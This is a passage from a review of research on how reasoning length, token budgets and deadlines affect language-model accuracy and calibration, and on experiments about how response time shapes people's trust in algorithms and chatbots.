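The effect of effort also varies by model. In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, on questions the models always got wrong, raising effort from low to high increased o3-mini's calibration error by 7 points and Claude's by only 2. Choosing a smaller model to save time can worsen results much more than lowering the effort of a large one. In *ConfidenceBench*, where lower scores are better, the large Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Picking answers at random with 25% confidence in each would have scored about 0.19.

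The difference in measures is enough to explain why Lacombe and colleagues disagree with Jurayj and colleagues. In experiments on a model's confidence in its own answers, a gain in accuracy is the best guide to whether more reasoning will help, and that gain depends largely on the task.

### When longer reasoning loses the right answer

More reasoning can also reduce accuracy. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) had each model answer after every step of its reasoning and checked whether any of those answers was right. The language model Qwen3 finished with the right answer on 58.3% of problems from the 2025 AIME. On another 33.3%, it gave the right answer at an earlier step but finished with a wrong one. The researchers call this harmful overthinking. In one example with a picture, a model correctly counted six bricks, then wrongly described some bricks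 as missing and changed its answer to five.

These figures exaggerate what a shorter budget could save, because stopping at the first right answer requires already knowing what it is. Luck inflates them too. Qwen3 took about 125 steps on each GPQA question, and a model that switches among four options for that long will often land on the right one by chance. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky hits should be more common on multiple-choice questions, yet models lost the right answer on 11% of the multiple-choice questions they had solved at some point, compared with 24% of the open-ended ones. That is a fair argument against pure guessing, but a model that switches between two plausible answers to an open-ended question, one of them right, would also count as having solved it, even if it had no good reason to prefer either.

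Although models can overthink, the fastest answer is not always the best. With no reasoning, Qwen3's accuracy on the AIME problems was 25.0%, less than half of its accuracy with its usual reasoning. But on AI2D, a test about diagrams, the vision model VL-Rethinker scored 82.4% without reasoning and 83.6% with it, so a designer could cut the reasoning there with almost no loss of accuracy.

Extra reasoning can improve accuracy on some tasks and reduce it on others. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B judged 96.0% of answers correctly when it had 10 tokens for its verdict, but 85.5% when it had 8,192. With the higher limit, it tended to follow the plausible steps in a solution and accept the wrong result. On questions about which noun a pronoun refers to, working through the sentence helped, and Qwen3-4B improved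 from 71.4% to 94.6% with the higher limit.

The length at which reasoning starts to do harm is harder to pin down. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that beyond about 7,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more right answers on 60 AIME problems than it gained. However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. From 8,000 tokens onwards, it reports 61 right answers lost and 43 gained, a net loss of 18, which would lower accuracy by 30 percentage points, yet its reported accuracy rises by about one point over the same range. Its broader finding that the easiest problems in another mathematics test needed about 1,000 tokens and the hardest about 7,500 is more plausible.

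### Deciding when to stop

If questions need such different amounts of reasoning, a fixed budget will waste time on some and cut others short. A simple alternative is to ask for an answer after every step and stop once it has stayed the same several times in a row. Caldarella and colleagues tried this on models that answer questions about images. Stopping after two unchanged answers cut the average reasoning from 17.2 steps to 5.1 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%. Many designers would accept that trade. But the share of questions on which a model reached the right answer and then ended on a wrong one rose from 10.1% to 14.1%, so the rule did not cure overthinking. A model can repeat a wrong answer for two steps that it would have corrected with more reasoning.

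*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a more careful rule. After each step, a small classifier uses the model's internal activity to estimate the chance that an answer given now would match the answer after full reasoning. The researchers use a separate set of questions to set how high this estimate must be before the model stops, so that the risk of stopping too soon stays below a chosen limit. In one example, the model reached the right answer at step 38 with an estimate of 0.72. The estimate fell to 0.48 as the model checked its work, then rose to 0.99 when it reached the same answer again.

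The rule saved up to 60% of the thinking tokens, with little effect on accuracy, on questions similar to those used to develop it. On three other tests of mathematics and science, it saved at most 20%. The statistical guarantee also applies only when new questions resemble those used to set the threshold, and a company may not know in advance what its users will ask.

The estimate describes whether the answer will change, so a system should not present it to users as the chance that the answer is right. The estimate can be very high when a model keeps reaching the same wrong answer. Wu and colleagues also tried a classifier that predicted correctness directly, but it was overconfident, partly because the model could not solve some of the test questions however long it reasoned. Either rule shortens the average wait, but neither guarantees an answer within three seconds. A system with a hard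 deadline still needs a fixed limit for questions on which the model is slow to settle on an answer.

### What a fast answer's confidence is worth

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) comes closest to a task-by-task comparison on recent models. Kale showed GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a problem, told them not to work on it yet, and asked how likely they were to solve it. After they had answered, Kale asked how likely their answer was to be right. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The second measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% if confidence were assigned at random.

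| Task | Model | Error before solving | Error after | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 19.4 | 57% | 61% |
| Trivia | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 66% | 70% |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.4 | 38.1 | 31.5 | 72% | 75% |
| Mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 | 50% | 79% |
| Logic puzzles | GPT-5.4 | 48.3 | 28.6 | 68% | 69% |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.1 | 47.2 | 77% | 70% |

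The "before" columns show the model's confidence in an answer that it then took time to work out. If it had answered immediately, it would probably have been less accurate on the mathematics and logic problems, so the same confidence would have been further from its actual accuracy.

In mathematics, a model's stated confidence deserves little weight if the model hasn't worked through the problem. Claude's early estimates did not predict at all which problems it would solve, but its later ones did so fairly well. A system without time to work through a problem should abstain or mark its answer as a guess, whatever confidence percentage it gives.

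On trivia, Claude and GPT-5.4 lost almost nothing by giving their confidence early, although Yoon and colleagues found a clear benefit from reasoning in smaller models. The reliability of the stated confidence depended more on the model than on the timing. Claude's confidence was off by 7 or 8 points and GPT-5.4's by more than 19. Confidence is also less reliable on obscure facts. When Kale translated the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, calibration stayed much the same, but it was substantially worse on new questions about local events in the Marathi-speaking region.

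Solving the logic puzzles made GPT-5.4's confidence much more accurate but Claude's much less accurate, so these results don't support a general rule. To judge a model's confidence, a user would have to know how that model behaves on this kind of puzzle.

A model should abstain when the material it has doesn't contain the answer to a question. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested this with questions about videos. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason first improved its recognition of unanswerable questions by 4 to 13 percentage points. Reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning barely changed its calibration score, but the share of its unsupported answers that described something not in the video rose from 87% to 96%. Such answers could be hard to catch because they include an invented observation as support.

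Even at its best, a model's stated confidence often doesn't match its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave at least 90% confidence to almost every answer. In one condition, its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. The exact accuracy depends on how one scores disputed answers, but confident mistakes were common under every method the researchers tried. Most of such a model's wrong answers would pass a 95% confidence threshold. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence over a wider range, which makes a threshold more useful.

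A company can correct for a model's overconfidence by testing it on the company's own questions and recording how often answers at each level of confidence are right. It might find that answers given with 98% confidence are right 83% of the time. The correction applies only to the thinking budget used in the test, so the company has to test again if it later cuts the budget to make answers faster.

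## Scoring models against a deadline

Even a well-calibrated answer is useless if it arrives too late. Most accuracy tests don't account for this, because they let a model take as long as it needs. Someone who uses such a test to choose a model for a three-second latency budget may trust the model too much. Some researchers now score models only on answers that arrive in time.

### Budgeted accuracy

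Budgeted accuracy is the share of all items that a model answers correctly within a budget, which can be set in tokens or seconds. Late answers count as wrong. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, with ten seconds for each. It answers 60 in time, 54 of them correctly, and would have answered another 30 correctly with no time limit. Its budgeted accuracy is 54%, compared with 90% on the questions it answered in time and 84% with no limit.

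Measuring accuracy at several budgets gives a curve. In *ThinkJev* (2026), researchers read off a model's answer at set points in its reasoning. The model was right 62.7% of the time at any point up to 256 tokens, 68.9% at 512, 77.4% at 1,024 and 81.4% at 2,048. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIL*, a test of models that process sound, summarise such a curve by the area under it:

area = (1/B) × Σ (A(b) + A(b + 1)) / 2, summed over b from 0 to B − 1

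Here A(b) is the accuracy within b tokens, and B is the largest budget. The area is the model's average accuracy over all budgets up to B. Joining the *ThinkJev* points with straight lines gives an average of about 74% for budgets up to 2,048 tokens.

The area under the curve can distinguish methods that reach the same accuracy at different speeds. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) describes one method that scores 0.90 by 350 tokens and another that stays near 0.84 until it jumps at 500 or 600. Their final scores are about the same, but the first has a higher average across budgets. In the paper's main experiments, though, the average and the final score ranked the methods in much the same order. The average also weights every budget equally, so a designer with a fixed limit should use the score at that limit instead.

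### When tokens and seconds disagree

Jin and colleagues count tokens rather than seconds because response time also depends on servers and networks. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't show how long users wait. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a home computer.

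The amount of text in a token also varies by language. According to *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, so a limit of 1,000 tokens leaves room for less than half as much reasoning in Greek.

The order in which a system generates its tokens matters too. Suppose it writes five answers of 1,000 tokens each and takes the most common one. At 100 tokens a second for each answer, this takes about 10 seconds if the system writes them side by side and 50 seconds if it writes them in turn, though both cost 5,000 tokens. Beam search, which extends several partial solutions and keeps the most promising, has to pause after every step to compare them. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, therefore charge for tokens and seconds separately when they choose a method for each question:

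value = accuracy − (price per token × tokens) − (price per second × seconds)

Slow tools reduce the advantage of a faster model. An agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, spends part of its time waiting for them. If a small model needs 2 seconds for each turn and a large one needs 8, then with an instant tool the small model gets 300 turns in ten minutes and the large one gets 75. If the tool takes 50 seconds, they get 11 and 10, so the small model's speed gains it only one extra turn.

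*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in text adventure games with an adjustable delay after each move. With no delay and 50 to 120 seconds to play, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 beat the 14- and 32-billion versions at the game *Detective*. With a delay of about 50 seconds, the largest version did best in all four games tested. The smallest versions did worse than the larger ones at every delay, so their speed did not make up for their lack of ability.

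### Rankings that change with the budget

The most accurate model under a large token budget may not be the most accurate under a small one. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models on 2,017 questions at seven limits between 64 and 4,096 tokens. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA. The table shows the most accurate model at three of the limits.

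| Test | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% |
| MATH-500 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 21.3% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% |
| GPQA | LLaMA-3 8B, 7.1% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% |

Some of these leads are small enough to be due to chance, including GPT-OSS's leads on MATH-500 and GPQA at 4,096 tokens. The reversal on GSM8K is clear. LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS by 14 points at 256 tokens and trailed it by about 15 at 1,024.

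Much of the reordering reflects how briefly each model writes. An answer cut off at the limit counted as wrong, so even the leader on GPQA at 256 tokens scored far below the 25% that random guessing would give on its four-option questions. Qwen-3 32B was the most accurate of the four models on the MATH-500 problems that all of them finished, at 86.7%, but it was a poor choice for a 4,096-token limit because it ran out of room on 59.7% of the GPQA questions.

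The budget also affects which questions are hard, since a model can't finish a long solution under a low limit. Guedes de Souza and Panisson argue that larger budgets also make some questions harder. On 25.8% of GPQA questions, LLaMA-3 8B answered correctly at one limit but incorrectly at a higher one. The figure was 19.1% when they excluded answers that the limit had cut short. They call this overthinking, but that explanation is doubtful because their prompts did not mention the limit and they used a setting meant to make the output repeatable. A model that finished its answer within 512 tokens should therefore have written the same answer under a limit of 4,096. Small differences between servers are a more likely cause, especially since they ran LLaMA-3 8B through three companies' services.

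If models succeed on different questions, choosing the right model for each one could raise scores considerably. At 4,096 tokens, always making the best choice would have beaten the best single model by 3.5 points on GSM8K, 12.8 on MATH-500 and 27.8 on GPQA. At 256 tokens, the GSM8K gap was 16.9 points. Luck explains part of the GPQA gap, because four models guessing at random among four options would include the right answer 68% of the time. A practical system would have to choose without knowing the answers. The researchers trained such a system on the mathematics questions and tested it on GPQA, where it averaged 22.9% across the budgets, compared with 23.4% for always using GPT-OSS.

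Rankings also change with the deadline when models are much stronger and time limits much longer. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on *OWE-Bench*, a set of 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, with full time limits of 4 to 18 hours. They also ran the models at fractions of those limits, down to 1/128. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. A company that chose Fable for its overall score but gave it half an hour for a four-hour job would have chosen the weaker of the two for that job.

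### What a deadline throws away

Budgeted accuracy gives every right answer the same value. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a more general curve, which replaces the share of right answers with the average value of what the system produces within the budget. That value depends on what happens when an answer is late. In an automated laboratory, for example, a chemical reaction continues while the model runs, so if the answer is late, the control software carries out a preset fallback action, such as rejecting the sample. The model's answer adds value only if it arrives in time and improves on the fallback.

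A system's average value per case under a deadline is the total value of its on-time answers divided by the number of cases. Multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of all answers overstates this when late answers would have been worth more. Suppose a system handles ten cases, and an answer's value is its gain over the fallback. Six answers arrive on time and are worth 1 each. Four arrive late and would have been worth 5 each. Only the on-time answers count, so the system delivers 6 / 10 = 0.6 per case. The average value of all ten answers is (6 × 1 + 4 × 5) / 10 = 2.6, and multiplying it by the 60% that arrive on time gives 0.6 × 2.6 = 1.56 per case.

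If t is the share of answers on time, the error is

t × (1 − t) × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers)

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.4 × (5 − 1) = 0.96, the difference between 1.56 and 0.6. The multiplication gives the correct figure if late and on-time answers are equally valuable, and too low a figure if late answers are worth less.

Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, tested whether models are late on the cases where they help most. They invented samples of optical fibre and quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals), with noisy measurements of each, so that they could calculate the exact probability p that a sample was good. Accepting a good sample earned 1 and accepting a bad one lost 1, so the expected gain from accepting was 2p − 1. Rejecting, which was also the fallback, earned 0. A tiny handling charge applied to both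 choices.

Claude Haiku 5.5 made the decisions in a fast mode, where it answers directly, and a thinking mode, where it reasons first. Without a deadline, thinking cut the average loss due to poor decisions from 0.268 to 0.057. For one sample that was almost certainly good, the model decided to reject it in fast mode and accept it in thinking mode. With a 2.1-second deadline, the thinking answer came too late, so the software rejected the sample.

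In the main experiment, the researchers collected one fast and one thinking answer to each of 1,200 new decisions, recorded when each answer arrived, and then calculated what a 2.1-second deadline would have done. About 45% of the thinking answers arrived in time. These gained 0.051 on average, while the late ones would have gained 0.251. Of the thinking answers that arrived in time, 96.1% contained no reasoning, because thinking mode lets the model vary how much it reasons. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning would have gained 0.53 on average, but all of them were late.

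Multiplying the averages predicts that thinking mode gains 0.073 per decision, but the actual gain was 0.023. Part of the gap arose because some kinds of decision were both slower and more valuable than others. Multiplying the averages within groups of similar decisions still predicted 0.047, roughly equal to fast mode's gain. A laboratory using that figure would have rated the two modes about equal, although fast mode delivered about twice as much.

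A repeat with 300 new decisions produced a similar overestimate, but this time fast mode was not ahead. The overestimate is therefore better established than the conclusion about which mode to use. The replay also cannot show that reasoning made the late answers valuable, because the model may have been slower on samples where any good answer was worth a lot. The result depends on what happens when an answer is late. When the researchers rescored the answers as if the sample were accepted by default, multiplying the averages understated the advantage of thinking at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds.

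Multiplying the averages misstates what a laboratory will get more often than it leads to the wrong choice of model, and the size of the error varies by model. On a separate set of 480 decisions, Claude Opus 5.5 would have gained 0.454 per decision if every answer had counted, but it delivered only 0.047 within 2.1 seconds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 in fast mode delivered 0.284. Yet using each scoring method to pick a model led to different results in only 4 of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value.

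A deadline that a model meets comfortably in testing can become impossible to meet when the server is busy. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a single chip with a 45-second deadline and sent it bursts of 8 or 56 requests.

| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total server output, tokens per second | 140 | 438 |
| Speed of each thinking answer, tokens per second | 35.8 | 17.4 |
| Average arrival of a thinking answer | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
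| Thinking answers that were valid and on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |

Under heavy load, the server tripled its total output but generated each answer at half the speed. The maximum length of an answer that arrives in time is its generation speed multiplied by the seconds left after the first token. That limit fell from about 1,500 tokens to 600, while a typical thinking answer under heavy load needed about 1,260. Fast-mode answers were seven tokens long, and all arrived in time at both loads. Sending every request at the same instant is a harsh test, and ordinary traffic might delay answers less.

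### Can models manage their own time?

A language model has no internal clock it could use to shorten its reasoning and answer before a deadline. Garikaparthi asked models how long they would take over short tasks such as writing a function, and GPT-5's typical estimate was six times too long. After tasks that had taken ten minutes, GPT-4o's estimate of the time spent was 30 seconds.

Ma and colleagues gave models a timer they could check and allowed them only three quarters of the time they normally took. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each finished just a third of a set of AIME mathematics problems in time. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, first on examples that met their deadlines and then with rewards. A late answer earned nothing, and a correct one earned more if it used more of the time available. The share of AIME problems finished on time rose from 30.0% to 53.3%, but accuracy rose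 only from 26.7% to 33.3%. On easier mathematics, where the model could more often solve the problem in the shorter time, the share finished on time rose less, from 48% to 56%, but accuracy rose more, from 42% to 52%.

Some newer agents keep time much better. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents by asking them to work on tasks for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra stopped within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. The agents could check a clock and relied on such cues. When the researchers removed timestamps from the records of finished runs, Sol's estimates of how long it had worked went from nearly exact to typically off by a factor of five.

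However, working for a full hour is a different skill from finishing within an hour. Fable often stopped early, which does no harm under a deadline. If the requested times had been deadlines with a 5% margin, Astra would have missed 34% of them, Fable 41% and Sol 48%, a much narrower spread. The agents might have been more punctual if the instructions had penalised lateness. Good timekeeping also doesn't mean that an agent uses the time well. Of 49 punctual Astra runs that the researchers read closely, 14 ended with the agent apparently finished and waiting for the time to pass.

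Telling an agent its time limit can change its work even if it never reaches that limit. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher with the eight-hour limit, although 38 of the 48 runs with that limit finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour. An operator who states a tight deadline as a precaution may therefore get worse work and save only time they didn't need.

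Models do worse still when several questions share one budget. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, showing the points for each question and setting a single token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, rather than looking for easy points first as a good student would, and ran short of tokens towards the end. In the 20-question exams, the amount of reasoning a question received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position but only 0.11 with its point value. On average, about a third of the reasoning in one set of exams went to questions that the same model had failed even with a large budget for that question alone.

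The order of the questions could therefore decide the result. When the easiest questions carried the most points, moving the hard ones to the front lowered the scores of the two strongest models, both versions of DeepSeek-V4, by 16 to 19 points on average. When advised to plan the budget, most models attempted more questions but still largely ignored the points. Answering each question separately with an equal share of the budget was a crude remedy, but it worked better on long exams. With 20 questions, it raised every model's score, by 5 points on average. With five questions, the shared budget did slightly better, so an equal split makes most sense when there are many questions and the later ones would otherwise get nothing.

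## Experiments that vary how long the machine takes to answer

A deadline can make a model less accurate, and response time can also change what people think of the same answer. Researchers study this second effect by varying the response time while keeping the answers identical, or at least equally good on average. The experiments give some support to the prediction that people trust quick answers more on easy questions and less on hard ones, but several appear to contradict each other.

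### Predictions described as fast or slow

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In a typical study, participants imagined being sales officers who had to consult either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. For each of six products, they read a sales forecast, such as 40 boxes, and how long it had taken. Some forecasts came "immediately" and others "after a long pause", but participants only read about these delays and did not wait themselves.

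In Study 3, 486 people rated the accuracy of such forecasts on a seven-point scale. They gave the colleague's slow forecasts 4.85 on average and the fast ones 3.34. They gave the algorithm, StatCast, 4.69 for slow forecasts and 4.91 for fast ones. Slowness lowered StatCast's rating by about a seventh as much as it raised the colleague's, and participants still rated a slow StatCast far above a fast colleague.

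Participants also judged that slow forecasts had taken more effort, whether a person or an algorithm had made them. Forecasts that seemed to take more effort were rated as more accurate when they came from the colleague, as the effort heuristic predicts, but not when they came from StatCast. Efendić and colleagues attribute the difference to beliefs about difficulty, since about 80% of participants called forecasting difficult for a human and a similar share called it easy for an algorithm. This explains why slowness doesn't increase trust in an algorithm, but not why it reduces it. The researchers suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug, but they did not test this.

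The question about accuracy in Study 3 reminded participants that the response had been quick or delayed, which may have enlarged the effects. Studies 1 and 2 had no such reminder and found the same pattern, though slowness helped the colleague much less.

Study 4 varied difficulty directly, in two versions with 100 people each. Participants read that a forecast was easy because nine or ten valid pieces of information were available, or very difficult because only one or two were. When the forecast was difficult, participants in both versions rated slow forecasts as more accurate than fast ones. When it was easy, they rated slow forecasts as less accurate in one version and about equally accurate in the other.

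These results combine the colleague and the algorithm. For the algorithm alone, averaged over easy and difficult forecasts, speed had no significant effect in either version. Slowness still helped the colleague more than the algorithm, so difficulty did not explain the whole gap between them. The difficult forecasts were difficult because data were missing, and a longer calculation can't supply missing data. A problem that takes many steps to solve would be a better test of whether people judge an algorithm more favorably when it takes longer.

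The gap in ratings between fast and slow algorithms grew with repetition. In Study 5, 236 people rated an algorithm's forecasts for 12 English football matches. One group read only about fast forecasts and the other only about slow ones. On the first match, the average rating was 4.77 for the fast algorithm and 4.33 for the slow one. By the twelfth, the averages were 4.74 and 3.96. The matches were still a week away, so participants could not have seen the slow algorithm make mistakes.

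In Study 6, 200 people rated how likely they were to disregard StatCast's forecast and consult a colleague instead. The average was 3.90 out of 7 after a slow forecast and 3.48 after a fast one. Another 50 people, who read nothing about timing, averaged 3.54. This is close to the fast-forecast average, so people probably expect an algorithm to be fast. If so, a slow forecast reduces their trust in it, while a fast one does little to increase it.

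In Study 7, 200 people saw a forecast for each of 12 football matches, each with an exact response time randomly assigned to be either about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13. They then chose three forecasts and earned 5 pence for each one that proved right. Of their 600 choices, 63.5% were fast forecasts, compared with the 50% or so expected if speed made no difference. The share was 59.3% among British participants and 67.6% among Americans, who said they knew less about the league. People may rely more on speed when they know little themselves, although the two groups could also differ in other ways. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who averaged more than ten seconds per forecast, but dropped the rule because it would have removed about half the sample.

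The penalty did not appear in a supplementary study in which participants read that the forecaster had average expertise. They rated slow forecasts as more accurate, whether a person or an algorithm made them.

### When the wait gives people time to think

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, found a benefit from slowness. Park's master's thesis on the same question, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), measured how people used an algorithm's advice in simple visual recognition tasks. Compared with participants who had a fast algorithm, those who had a slow one followed it more when it was good and somewhat less when it was bad.

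In other words, people were better at telling good algorithms from bad ones. Most chatbot users need to spot the occasional wrong answer from an algorithm that is usually right, which is a different skill.

In interviews, Park's participants said they had often spent the wait thinking about the task and comparing their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. The delay therefore gave them more time before they had to decide, as well as suggesting something about the algorithm. The participants who read about StatCast's long pauses gained no such time. The two sets of results don't really conflict, because a delay could make an algorithm look worse and still help people use it well.

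### Waiting for a chatbot's first word

Tan and colleagues made people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a real chatbot, GPT-4o, to start each answer, and analysed the results from 240 participants. Each participant had the same delay throughout and did three tasks, either creative, such as writing a slogan, or advisory, such as improving a reply to a friend who was considering a career change. Participants rated the answers once, at the end.

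Ratings of thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 out of 7 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness ratings were highest at 9 seconds, averaging 6.44 compared with 6.19 at 2 seconds. The usefulness rating at 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either. The delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent, how often they copied the chatbot's text or how demanding they found the work.

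The result for usefulness is the weaker of the two. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, and the p-value for usefulness was 0.028. If delay affected none of the ratings and the ratings were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 18%. Chance is a less likely explanation for the thoughtfulness result, which had a p-value of 0.007.

Delay had no significant effect on trust. Participants rated the statement "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant", and the group averages ranged from 5.80 to 6.19. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warned that people who equate waiting with quality "may place undue trust in slower systems". That concern is reasonable, and the researchers raise it too, but their experiment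 did not show that trust rose.

Exclusions could also have affected the comparison. The researchers dropped 63 people whose median wait was more than 20% longer than intended, making the cut-offs 2.4, 10.8 and 24 seconds. A slow connection that added a second to someone's median wait would have excluded them from the 2-second group but not from the other two. The final groups contained 79, 80 and 81 people, so if they started out equal in size, each lost a similar number, which is reassuring.

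Even so, the groups could have lost different kinds of people. The 2-second group might have lost anyone with a slightly slow connection, while the 20-second group lost only those with severe delays. This could have raised or lowered the ratings. Analyzing the data from all 63 people would show whether the exclusions mattered.

Many participants did not notice the wait. About 27% of the 2-second group, 66% of the 9-second group and 82% of the 20-second group reported a delay. Of the 140 people who reported one, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 45% said it made little or no difference. A few found the longest waits worrying. One person who waited 20 seconds for advice wondered whether their internet connection had failed.

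### Answers that appear all at once

A chatbot can also seem too fast. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site stored answers to repeated prompts. When a stored answer from the same model was available, the site randomly either showed it or had the model write a new one. Stored answers typically took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, while new ones typically took 4.3 seconds and appeared gradually as the model wrote them.

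In 474 votes that picked a winner between a stored answer and a new one, the stored answer won 22% of the time. Chen and colleagues then compared the votes for 265 texts that had appeared gradually in some votes and all at once in others. These texts won 57% of the votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to label a text "incorrect" when it appeared all at once.

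Some of this penalty came from the contrast with a rival answer that was still being written. But stored answers received fewer thumbs-up even when both answers appeared at once. Visitors may have assumed that little work had gone into an instant answer, or they may have found gradual text easier to follow. The data can't separate these explanations, because the stored answers differed in both speed and display. The prompts were also unusual, since only repeated ones qualified, and many were short questions such as "What is the capital of France?"

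Chen and colleagues also examined whether answers that appeared gradually fared differently when they took longer than usual. They used day-to-day variation in how busy a provider's servers were, which was unrelated to any one visitor's question. Across about 80,000 votes, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of doubling an answer's time on its chance of winning was −5.4 to +1.4 percentage points, so slower answers had no detectable advantage.

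Doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor would ask a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23%. Most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were 55 seconds or more. The votes could not show this effect when both models were slow, because a delay that affects both answers gives neither an advantage.

The researchers found a similar pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from 2023 to 2025. Users were less likely to send another message after a slower reply, although for GPT-4-class models the researchers could not detect an effect of busy servers alone. People can stop for many reasons, such as already having what they need, so fewer follow-up messages do not necessarily mean less trust.

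### Speed as a sign of confidence

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments on how confident people and machines seem. In the first, 113 participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, participants guessed how confident the person or robot had been, from 0 to 100. The same procedure generated the choices and response times of both.

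Participants judged faster choices to be more confident, and this held when the researchers accounted for how difficult each choice was and whether it was right. On average, they guessed the robot's confidence to be 54 and the person's to be 46. The same difference in response time changed their guesses about the robot by about a quarter more than their guesses about the person.

When an algorithm replaced the robot and the task was to say which of two countries had the larger population, the machine still seemed more confident than the person, but by a smaller margin. When the task was to recognise emotions in faces, the algorithm and the person seemed about equally confident overall, though faster choices still looked more confident. Colombatto and Fleming therefore suspected that beliefs about ability explained the machine's advantage. In their last experiment, participants first watched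 two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. When the two later performed equally well, participants still judged the one that had done better earlier to be slightly more confident (59 versus 55).

In another of the experiments, participants made a choice, saw advice and could then change their minds. They switched more often when the advice came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, although both were equally accurate. The researchers varied only who gave the advice, so they did not test whether people follow faster advice more often.

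### Pauses in spoken conversation

People mind a pause of a few seconds more in speech. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people talked to nine characters in virtual reality, including a hotel receptionist and a waiter. A language model wrote the replies, which began after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When the characters stood silent during the wait, participants rated those that took 6.5 seconds as less engaging and less competent than those that took 1.5, felt more awkward with them and were less willing to talk to them again. Asked which character they liked least, 33 of the 54 named one that had taken 6.5 seconds. Chance alone would give about 18.

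Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above 4 seconds harm the experience. The exact threshold is uncertain because they tested nothing between 4 and 6.5 seconds. Apart from how quick the characters seemed, only engagement differed significantly between those two delays. The competence rating is also hard to interpret as a measure of trust because it covered whether a character was "reliable, competent, and interactive", and a character that pauses for a long time may seem less interactive without seeming less reliable.

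### Why the results differ

The table shows how much the experiments differed in the delays they used and in how people encountered them.

| Experiment | Response times | How people encountered them | Effect of the slower response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efendić and colleagues, Study 7 | About 2 or 12 seconds | Read a number | Lower ratings of quality; people chose fewer slow forecasts |
| Park | A faster or slower algorithm | Waited | People followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less |
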